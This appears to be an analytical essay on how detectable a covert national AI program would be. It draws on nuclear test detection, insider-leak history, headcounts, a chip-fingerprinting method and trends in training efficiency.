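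The air samples corrected a serious mistake by American intelligence, which had thought a Soviet bomb possible by mid-1950 but most likely in mid-1953. CIA analysts repeated the later date three days before Truman's announcement. The agency's own agents had learned that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were producing a form of calcium used to make uranium metal, but the analysts had not taken this into account. Soviet leaders did not know that the Americans could detect a test, and had wanted to keep the bomb secret so that the United States would not speed up its own program.

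### What the monitoring network can detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, the organization preparing for its enforcement, plans an International Monitoring System of 321 stations and 16 laboratories (CTBTO, 2025). By February 2026, 307 of these 337 facilities were operating (CTBTO, 2026).

The system uses four kinds of sensor. The full plan includes 170 seismic stations, which record vibrations in the ground, and 60 infrasound stations, which record sound too low for people to hear, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and radionuclide stations sample the air, much as the B-29s did.

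Seismic stations usually provide the first evidence of an underground test. Explosions and earthquakes produce different mixtures of waves because an explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other. The mixtures are harder to tell apart in small events. Radioactive particles or gases can prove that an explosion was nuclear, but they may take days to reach a station, and a well-contained test may release hardly any.

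The CTBTO says the network can identify explosions equivalent to at least about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The network has detected all six North Korean tests. In April 2026 the organization's head, Robert Floyd, said he was "way less confident" about smaller explosions, according to the news outlet Rudaw.

A dispute over China shows what can happen below that threshold. In February 2026, after reports that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020, the CTBTO (2026) said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time. Eleven days later, it added that its stations had recorded two very small events in western China on the day of the alleged test, 12 seconds apart. They were too weak for anyone to establish the cause from these data alone. Inspectors could visit the area if the treaty were in force, but nine states,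 including the United States and China, have yet to ratify it.

American researchers are trying to improve detection of "decoupled" nuclear tests, in which a large underground space muffles the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that used ordinary explosives for this purpose.

Doubts about small tremors also complicated talks on a complete test ban in 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections of suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. If the Soviet Union had 70 unexplained tremors a year (an invented number) and one was a test, inspectors choosing at random would have had a 4% chance of visiting the right site with three inspections and a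 10% chance with seven. Inspectors would have improved their odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but seven visits still could not have settled every case.

Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The Soviet Union had to weigh every extra inspection against the risk of espionage. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

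### Bombs without tests

Nobody had tested the design of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. The bomb fired one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and its designers were confident that this would work. Three weeks earlier, the United States had tested a more complicated plutonium design in New Mexico, and it later used that design on Nagasaki.

South Africa built its six bombs on the simpler principle and never carried out a full test of one. It did prepare a test site in the Kalahari Desert, but the Soviet Union spotted the work by satellite in 1977, and South Africa abandoned the site under foreign pressure. Other governments suspected that it had the bomb but got confirmation only in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built the weapons and already dismantled them.

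Even an apparent test can leave doubt. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa that looked like a small nuclear explosion. Many experts suspect that Israel was responsible, but no government has confirmed it.

Chemical weapons need no test that foreign instruments could detect, since chemists can measure an agent's effects in a laboratory and an army can test shells on a closed range. AI's lack of a test explosion therefore matters only when comparing it with nuclear programs. It matters most for nuclear programs that use plutonium or aim for warheads light enough for missiles, because their designers have a stronger reason to test.

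### What a successful AI project would reveal

AI developers also test a new model, by giving it problems and scoring its answers. These tests run inside the data center, so outsiders generally learn how good the model is only when its owner uses or releases it.

The clearest evidence is a public release, which lets researchers anywhere try the model, but a covert program has every reason to avoid one. If the state used its model for cyberattacks, victims might notice that the attacks were unusually fast, numerous or inventive, but they would have to work out who was responsible and whether skilled people could have done the same without the model. A model that accelerated weapons research might lead to visible new weapons, though probably after a long delay.

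The state might also start behaving differently. Burr connects Stalin's later support for North Korea's plan to invade the South with the confidence he gained from the Soviet bomb. But a government can become bolder for many reasons, and its rivals might not guess that AI was one of them.

A state that wants an advantage from its model has to use it, and heavy use creates more chances of exposure. The exception is using the model to do AI research. A developer could run thousands of copies on that work without releasing anything or attacking anyone, and outsiders would see at most a busy data center. People who fear a sudden leap to superintelligence worry most about this use.

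### The surprise of January 2025

In 2024 OpenAI prepared to release its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The company told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). Five months later, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, a rival model that needed much less computing power than American experts expected. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's work with military and intelligence officials, called this a "jarring moment" for the company and the US government.

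OpenAI's estimate of its lead was right. What it had not expected was that the first laboratory to catch up would be Chinese.

DeepSeek had published papers about its earlier models and had let the public try a preview of its reasoning model two months before the full release. Yet policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to a report in The Cipher Brief that AI Frontiers quotes. The report inferred that intelligence agencies had not warned them. Public statements are imperfect evidence of what the agencies knew, since analysts may have written warnings that nobody read. Either way, the policymakers missed a development they could have followed online.

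The case is therefore worrying, but it is weak evidence about whether a covert program could hide. As with the calcium in 1949, somebody had useful information and the right people did not act on it. A government that took the threat more seriously could fix some of that. But if the next developer kept its model secret, there would be no public release to correct the government's mistakes, as there was with R1.

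### Traces of the chips in the model

A finished model can carry physical evidence of the chips used to make it. On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that six models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States requires a license to export those chips to China, and nobody has reported one. Developers often reveal little about their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no recoverable public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it studied.

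The method uses the random numbers that a chip assigns to a model's weights before training begins. The chip divides this work among parallel threads, with 2,048 for each processor core. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 cores and so use 270,336 threads. The two types of Blackwell chip have 148 and 152 cores, and so use 303,104 and 311,296 threads. The number of threads determines which weight gets each random number.

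Training then alters most of the weights, but some hardly change, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data. The researchers searched for the starting number and thread count that best reproduced the surviving pattern. They then checked the result against weights they had kept out of the search (Owen, 2026, *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*). For two of the models, they also confirmed the match on actual Blackwell chips.

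A search that tries enough combinations will find some good matches by luck. Researchers measure the strength of a match in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds ordinary random variation. If *N* combinations produce normally distributed scores, the highest will be around

√(2 ln *N*).

Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations, which puts the threshold for ruling out luck at about 7.7 sigma, close to its own figure of 8. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

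The method could still be wrong for some other reason, so Unemployment Labs tested it on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It identified all 24 correctly, but the sample was small. A method that misidentified 12% of models would still get all 24 right about 5% of the time (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the test alone cannot rule out an error rate of that size.

The main known alternative is an AMD chip in an unusual configuration, which can produce the same pattern. For one DeepSeek model, the researchers found 377 values on which Nvidia and AMD chips would differ. The published weights matched Nvidia on 363 of them and AMD on none. The researchers could not exclude AMD for the other five models, though they consider AMD very unlikely. The United States also restricts exports of that AMD chip to China.

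The fingerprint identifies the chips that created a model's starting values, and those chips probably also trained the model. It does not show where the chips were or who owned them, so the Chinese companies could have rented Blackwells abroad.

American officials had made the accusation first. In February 2026, two months before the matching models came out, Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reported that one official said DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwells. In July, a White House official said Moonshot had acquired servers with one type of Blackwell and used others in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The fingerprint's main value was that anyone could check it, so a government could cite such evidence in public without exposing a spy.

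Unemployment Labs also estimated that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for about two to three months. At the conversion rate Epoch AI used for Megaspeed's missing chips, 3,000 Blackwells equal about 6,700 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite searches become unreliable below about 10,000. Unemployment Labs' estimates are rough, and the highest range reaches 8,000 Blackwells. They also leave out the chips used for earlier experiments. Still, some of China's leading models may have come from clusters that a satellite search could miss.

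The method is less useful against a covert program because it requires a copy of the model, which a spy or defector would have to supply if the state never released it. Developers also now know about the fingerprint and may be able to avoid leaving it. Soviet spies learned how the Americans had detected the 1949 test, but no country can explode a bomb in the open air without releasing debris.

### What the missing test costs

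A state must produce fissile material before it can test its first bomb, and inspectors try to catch it at that earlier stage. Pakistan could probably assemble a bomb by the late 1980s but did not test one until 1998. The secret nuclear programs in Iraq, Iran and Syria all came to light without a test. A test comes too late to help anyone stop a first bomb, so the lack of a comparable event in AI does not make a covert program harder to expose in time.

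A test can still give warning of an arsenal. According to Burr, the Soviet Union could deliver only a few bombs at the end of 1951, and large-scale production started in 1953. The United States therefore had about two years to prepare for even a small Soviet arsenal. Without the air samples, it might have kept expecting the first bomb in 1953.

Rivals would probably have much less time between a first success and widespread use with AI than with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had to make more plutonium for every new bomb, while an AI developer can copy a finished model in hours and run it on the chips that trained it. Even a clear announcement of success might therefore come too late to help rivals.

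The lack of a test explosion would do more harm to governments' confidence in what they know. The 1949 samples ended most of the argument about whether the Soviet Union had the bomb. If two governments disagreed about how advanced a covert AI project was, they might have no comparable evidence to settle it, and a rival could overestimate the project as easily as underestimate it. This uncertainty is a serious problem for deterrence based on what a rival's AI can do, but it would matter less under a treaty that banned large training runs regardless of what they produced.

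## How many people a secret program needs

Someone working inside a covert AI program could tell a foreign government what the chips are computing and how good the models are, which satellites can't show. The more people a program needs, the more chances investigators have of finding such a person. Frontier AI developers have much smaller staffs than the first atomic bomb projects did, but the totals for those projects include people who did very different jobs.

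### Scientists, operators and builders

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs, employed about 129,000 people at its peak in June 1944. About 84,500 of them were construction workers, 40,500 ran the plants and 1,800 were military personnel. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the project's personnel report, which gives a peak of 125,310 for contractors' employees alone. At most a couple of thousand of these worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

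Peak employment understates how many people could have talked, because workers who left could still reveal what they had learned. In an average month, about a fifth of the construction workers left Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project before the war ended, nearly four times the peak.

Estimates for the Soviet nuclear program depend on whether they include miners. A 1950 CIA report, cited in David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, put the total at 330,000 to 460,000 people, including at least 255,000 miners in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe but only 5,000 to 8,000 people in research. Wellerstein mentions a total of about 600,000 without citing a source. Many of the workers were prisoners. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* quotes CIA documents that describe about 60,000 convicts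 and 25,000 captured soldiers at one plutonium site, Chelyabinsk-40.

The best-known staff figures for the Soviet biological program come from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. He put Biopreparat's staff at about 30,000 and the whole program's at about 60,000. The Soviet chemical program had large institutes and factories, but there is no agreed total for its staff, and only a small part of them worked on the Novichok agents.

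For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted the people whom developers credited in their technical papers. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 (85 of them "core"), Meta named 529 for Llama 3 (222 core), and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini (712 core). These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the companies defined "contributor" differently. OpenAI's list, for example, leaves out the Microsoft staff who supplied the computers.

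Company headcounts are larger than the number of people who develop a model because they include sales, legal and product staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ several thousand people, though DeepSeek reportedly had only about 200 when it released R1. Far fewer people understand a whole training run, since most contributors work on one part of it, such as the data or the network between chips. Nobody has published a count of those who do, but several dozen seems a reasonable guess for one model.

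A large data center also needs people to build and run it. Construction at Stargate's Abilene site takes a few thousand workers, while a finished data center usually needs a few hundred at most.

| Program | Research and design | Operations | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, June 1944 | About 2,000 at Los Alamos, and more at other laboratories | 40,500 | 84,500 |
| Soviet nuclear program, 1950 (CIA estimate, without miners) | 5,000–8,000 | 20,000–30,000 | 50,000–60,000 |
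| One frontier AI model, 2023–24 | About 300–1,250 named contributors | Up to a few hundred per large data center | A few thousand per large data center |

The gap is widest for operators and builders and much narrower for researchers. Gemini has nearly as many listed contributors as Los Alamos had staff. The table also compares AI with two crash programs that had to invent nearly everything. South Africa had only a few hundred people working on its bombs at a time, so a small nuclear weapons program can need no more people than an AI company.

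### The physicists who stopped publishing

An insider can expose a program by defecting, by talking to a journalist, or by spying for another government while staying in the job. Outsiders may also notice when a specialist drops out of public life.

This last kind of clue helped reveal the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. In 1939 refugee physicists in the United States urged their colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission. In April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most American scientists to comply, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history. Two years later Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed from library journals that the papers had stopped. He concluded from this alone that the Americans must be working on a bomb in secret, and in April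 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet program. Stalin had other warnings too, since Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on bomb research there.

An analyst who watched for scientists to stop publishing, as Flyorov did, would learn less about AI. The leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, and a researcher who stops publishing has probably joined one of them. It would be more suspicious if dozens of specialists left their jobs at about the same time and no employer announced hiring them.

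Such a search is feasible only if there are few specialists. The MIRI draft estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands, but counting every software engineer would raise the number to tens of millions, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. An intelligence agency could keep a list of tens of thousands of people, but watching all of them closely would be a huge task.

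### A simple model of secrecy

Suppose that a program has *N* insiders and that each has the same probability *p* of exposing it in any year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that it stays secret for *t* years is then

(1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

For small *p*, this is close to e^(−*pNt*), so doubling the staff has the same effect as doubling the time. The table shows the chance of keeping the secret for five years.

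| Yearly chance that one insider exposes it | 100 insiders | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 0.7% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a program the size of the Manhattan Project has practically no chance of staying secret for five years, while one with 1,000 insiders is more likely than not to do so. On these assumptions, a covert AI program would be much easier to keep secret than a large nuclear one. But this conclusion depends heavily on *p*, which history suggests varies enormously.

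### Thirty thousand who kept quiet

Biopreparat is a hard test for the model. If 30,000 people worked there for 16 years, they worked 480,000 person-years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the model would predict about 48 exposures in that time and put the chance of none at about 1 in 10²¹. One defection in 480,000 person-years implies a *p* of about 2 in a million. The staff grew gradually, so the real total was lower, perhaps by half, which would raise *p* to about 4 in a million.

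That estimate rests on a single event, and Western agencies may have had informants they never revealed. Even so, *p* must have been tiny. Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, the security services watched them closely, and they risked prison or execution for revealing state secrets. Many employees also knew little beyond their own tasks. If only a tenth of the employees knew enough to expose the program, *p* for that group would still be just 20 to 40 in a million.

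Historians know of at least four people at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, Ted Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. If an average of 2,000 people worked at the laboratory for two and a half years, that is 5,000 person-years, or one spy for every 1,250 person-years. This rate is 200 to 400 times Biopreparat's.

Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what this history might mean for AI. Soviet leaders might not have trusted the design of the plutonium bomb if it had come from a single source, but they received it from two separate spies, which reassured them that it was not American disinformation.

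American counterintelligence did catch some spies. The National Counterintelligence Center says the project's investigators found about a hundred instances of espionage. By early 1943 security agents knew that Communists at a Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. They identified the employees responsible, who lost their jobs, and some were drafted into the army. But the investigators learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war. Fuchs escaped suspicion until 1949, when British and American codebreakers matched details in decrypted Soviet cables to his career.

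The Manhattan Project's leaders knowingly took risks with staff. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered that J. Robert Oppenheimer be cleared to lead Los Alamos despite his past Communist ties, because he considered Oppenheimer essential. A covert AI program might have to take similar risks, since few people have the skills it needs and some of the best may be hard to vet. AI Frontiers notes that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally came from China, which would complicate background checks for a secret American project.

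Most of the Los Alamos spies acted out of ideology rather than for money. Hall, who was 19 when he approached the Soviets, feared that an American monopoly on the bomb would let the United States blackmail other countries. Someone working on a secret superintelligence project might have a similar fear about their own government. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that future AI spies might also be motivated by nationalism, money, or a belief that software should be open to everyone.

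Yet the same wartime project stayed secret from Germany and Japan, as far as anyone knows. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that investigators never found any Axis espionage against it. The Soviet Union had sympathizers among the scientists at Los Alamos and Nazi Germany had hardly any, so an insider's willingness to talk depends partly on which country would get the information.

### Who counts as an insider

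Most people on the Manhattan Project could not have revealed its purpose because they did not know it. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* recounts that Bill Wilcox, who worked at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would work on and was told only that it was secret. In 1945 *Life* magazine guessed that at most a few dozen people in the country had understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. By that guess, *N* was closer to 1,000 than to 125,000.

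Groves achieved this by compartmentalization, a rule that each person should know only what the job required. The rule slowed the work, and the physicist Leo Szilard later told Congress that without it the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier. Szilard strongly opposed the policy and may have exaggerated, but even a shorter delay would hurt a covert program that is racing a rival. Another physicist, Edward Condon, left Los Alamos after about a month, partly because he found the policy intolerable.

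AI developers could divide some knowledge among their staff without much loss. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. Only small groups would have to work under the strictest security. Limiting access would make the model harder to steal but would do less to hide the program, because a researcher can know about a forbidden training run without being able to copy the resulting model.

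Construction workers would know even less about a data center's purpose. A worker who installed magnets at Oak Ridge might have wondered what they were for, but nobody would be surprised to see AI chips in a data center. However, if a treaty required states to declare every large site, a worker could expose an undeclared one just by reporting its location.

### Why insiders don't act independently

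In the model, each insider's chance of staying silent is independent of the others'. But real insiders share an employer, a security service and a political system, so they tend to stay silent together.

Suppose investigators do not know how strict a government's security is, and think *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. A program with 1,000 insiders would have a 0.7% chance of staying secret for five years in the first case and a 99.5% chance in the second, which averages about 50%. Putting the average *p*, about 1 in 2,000, into the formula would give only 8%. That makes the secret look much harder to keep than it is, because it ignores that all the insiders work under the same security, whether strict or lax.

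The conditions that keep insiders quiet can also change suddenly for all of them at once. Vil Mirzayanov described the Novichok program in public soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Syria disclosed its hidden uranium after Assad fell. Insiders who have kept quiet for decades may all become willing to talk within a few months. Their accounts are useful to historians but may come too late to help enforce a treaty.

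One leak can also make the next more or less likely. A foreign service that has one source may soon have another, as when Greenglass's sister and brother-in-law, Ethel and Julius Rosenberg, drew him into spying. But a government that discovers a leak will probably tighten its security.

For these reasons, headcount alone is a poor guide to whether a program will stay secret. Biopreparat had about 15 times as many staff as Los Alamos but, by these estimates, far fewer leaks. A covert AI program of 1,000 people with Biopreparat's *p* of 2 in a million would have a 98% chance of lasting ten years without an insider exposing it. With the Los Alamos rate, its chance would be about 0.03%.

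### Rewards, interviews and secure offices

Some proposals are meant to raise *p* by making it safer or more profitable to talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. According to the paper, whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective of the eight.

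The paper's model for rewards is a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects from their employers. The program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It would not transfer easily to a treaty, because a government running a covert program is unlikely to pay a fine, so other governments would have to fund the rewards. The paper also proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more than money to someone who fears prison.

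Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials. The paper suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a frightened witness would be less likely to speak freely with one of its officials in the room. The paper also lists polygraph tests, but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. A failed test could at most justify a closer look. Undercover agents might pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who would join.

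*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a way for employees to report violations even if their government watches their phones and computers. AI companies would regularly send staff to an office that the inspectors had secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so an employee who reported something would not stand out. The inspectors could show each visitor the employer's declarations about that person's work. An employee who knew of no violation might still reveal one by mentioning, for instance, that the declared experiments did not match the real ones.

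Interviewing staff could work well for a declared company that was cheating, but it is much less useful against a covert program, whose staff would not be on any list the state gave inspectors. Inspectors could compare the list with published papers and social media to see which specialists were missing. Interviews might also work well in small professions. One researcher interviewed for the study estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and a state might need such people to defeat monitoring devices on chips. Interviewing everyone in the supply chain would be impractical, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees.

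The study rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programs, interviews and espionage as unclear, because all three depend on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Rewards for whistleblowers might attract false accusations, though governments could reduce them by paying only after a claim is independently confirmed.

A ban might also shrink the pool of willing researchers. The June 2026 paper guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls this figure speculative. The guess is more plausible for private companies and academics than for a state program, because researchers whose own government has asked them to break a treaty have little reason to fear that it will prosecute them.

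### When AI does the research

AI systems that do AI research could greatly reduce *N*. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that human researchers still mattered in mid-2026 but predicts that the balance will shift substantially toward AI systems within several years. Most AI research now needs both experts and compute. Once AI systems can do the experts' work, a covert program would need only compute, and copies of a model are much harder to find than people.

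Suppose a covert program has 1,000 researchers and 500 other staff who know about it, and *p* is 1 in 1,000. Its chance of staying secret for five years is about 0.06%. If automation cuts the researchers to 50, the chance rises to 6%. If the program also needs only 50 other staff, the chance is 61%. Once AI has replaced most of the researchers, secrecy therefore depends mainly on how many other staff the program still needs. Automation could also shorten the work, leaving less time for anyone to talk.

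People would still have to order the project, pay for it, supply the chips and electricity, and build and maintain the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists all of them, along with security guards, lawyers and purchasing staff, as possible sources of information about an undeclared data center. Many would not know what the chips were doing but could still report where the site was.

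Automation would make more difference at a declared data center. The builders and technicians there have nothing to report, because the site is legal. If AI systems wrote the code and ran the experiments, the only human witnesses to a forbidden training run might be a few officials and engineers whom the government had chosen for their loyalty. The study suggests requiring AI systems that work as engineers to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. A government that wanted to cheat would first need someone to remove that behavior, which would add perhaps only one or two witnesses.

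AI may also reduce the staff that secret nuclear and chemical programs need, as Allison and Herzog's scenarios assume. But those programs still need people to run centrifuges, reactors and chemical plants, while much of the work in an AI program already happens on computers.

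## Whether rising efficiency makes hiding easier

Automation could shrink a covert program's staff, and better methods could reduce the number of chips it needs. A site too big to hide today might be easy to hide in a few years. How much this helps the program depends on which requirements are falling, how fast, and whether it only has to reach a certain level of capability or must overtake its rivals.

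### Methods, chips and prices

People who say that AI is becoming more efficient may mean any of three trends.

For a covert program, the most important efficiency gain is the fall in the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, which developers achieve with better algorithms and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement at two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that it might be sixtyfold, counting only models that matched an earlier capability with less compute than any model before them. This last measure is the closest to a covert program's position, since such a program could copy what others had already done.

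The estimates differ so much because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. Researchers also tend to assume that all laboratories are equally good at any one time. Epoch AI acknowledges a criticism that dropping this assumption could make one of its estimates as much as nine times lower. A simpler comparison supports the lower end of the range. A small model that OpenAI released in 2025 took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored far better on a general knowledge test, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

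Chips are also doing more computation per watt, though this trend is much slower. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year, which doubles efficiency about every two years. This reduces the electricity and cooling a site needs, but only if the program can get new chips, because chips hidden in 2026 will be no more efficient in 2030.

The third trend is the falling price of a fixed level of performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this price falls 13-fold a year. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest when a performance level is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years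 later.

This is the price of running a finished model, so it doesn't measure how quickly training gets easier. The price trend also partly reflects the other two trends and competition among sellers, so multiplying the three rates would count some gains twice. It matters most for a state that already has a dangerous model and wants to run many copies.

### From 200,000 chips to 7,400

Suppose that a task needs 200,000 H100s today and that better methods cut the necessary computation threefold a year. Three years later, the same task would need

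200,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 7,400 chips.

The power needed would fall from about 260 megawatts to less than 10. The site would also drop below 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite searches become unreliable. The result depends heavily on the rate, as the table shows.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Chips needed after three years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 16 chips are enough |
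|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 25,000 | 4.3 years | 13.6 years |
| Threefold | 7,400 | 2.7 years | 8.6 years |
| Tenfold | 200 | 1.3 years | 4.1 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1 | 9 months | 2.3 years |

The last column uses the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. The sixtyfold figure is hard to believe over several years, since one chip would end up doing the work of 200,000.

One reason to doubt that rising efficiency makes hiding easier is that some improvements work best at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, though the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸.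 A program that kept shrinking its training runs would lose part of such gains. This loss is unlikely to stop a program with 7,400 H100s, which can do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, but it might matter for a program with only 16.

Another source of efficiency is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and used 3% of the compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first. Distillation could help a covert program match models it can already use, but would help it much less to surpass them.

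Governments could also try to slow the rise in efficiency. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a halt lasting more than a few months would need restrictions on research as well as chips. If restrictions held efficiency gains to 1.3-fold a year (an invented figure), a task that needs 200,000 chips would take more than 11 years to become possible with 10,000. But research is one of the hardest things for inspectors to monitor, and restrictions cannot erase knowledge of methods already published.

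### The frontier moves on

The usual reply is that while a fixed level of capability gets easier to reach, the leading companies keep improving their models. In 2025, the best open models that ran on a single consumer chip were a year or less behind the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

The leaders stay ahead mostly by spending more on computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a company that used 200,000 chips kept up that pace, three years later it would be using the equivalent of

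200,000 × 5³ = 25 million chips.

A covert program with 7,400 chips could then do what the company did three years earlier, but the company would have about 3,400 times as much compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the same pattern in data on past models. The compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the study period, while frontier progress came mainly from using more compute.

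A hidden stock of chips also becomes a smaller share of the world's total as that total grows. Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continued, 200,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 1% of the world's stock in late 2025 to about 0.03% three years later.

None of this would apply under a halt, because the leaders would have stopped growing.

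### A covert program with 500,000 chips

The AI Futures Project relies on this reply in Plan A, its scenario for a deal between the United States and China. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, while declared companies continue to make progress under supervision. In one branch of the scenario, a covert program has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research and development, so the covert program has about one two-hundredth of the computing power that declared developers have for research.

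Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that a state hiding as much as 1.5% of the world's compute, or about 3 million H100-equivalents, would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A program with 500,000 H100-equivalents should need at least as long. The forecasters estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute (200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an 80% range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence.

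The program is large in absolute terms, though small compared with the rest of the world. At 40% of their rated speed, 500,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. By early 2026, the largest models had probably used more training compute than that. The chips would also draw about 650 megawatts, so the state would have to spread them among many sites to hide them.

A rough model shows what has to be true for the program to need more than ten years. Let effective compute be the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the covert program's effective compute grows *h*-fold a year and that of the declared developers grows *d*-fold, it closes a 200-fold gap in

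ln 200 ÷ ln(*h* ÷ *d*) years.

This exceeds ten years only if *h* ÷ *d* is below 200^(1/10), or about 1.7. A covert program that gains nothing on everyone else never catches up, but the forecast is wrong if the program can gain more than about 70% a year.

Leaked methods alone would not close the gap, because the declared developers would use the same methods on far more chips. The forecasters still worry about leaks, since a covert program that copies others' discoveries can progress with little research of its own. Under Plan A, declared developers therefore advance mainly by adding chips, which do not leak, and face strict limits on new algorithms.

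This creates a different weakness, because a covert program would not obey the limits on algorithms. Suppose declared developers double their chips each year but keep the same methods, while the covert program keeps the same chips but triples the efficiency of its methods each year. The covert program would catch up in about 13 years. If its efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would need only 3.3 years. But past rates of improvement came from an industry with thousands of researchers and most of the world's AI chips for experiments. A covert program with a small fraction of those researchers or chips would probably improve much more slowly.

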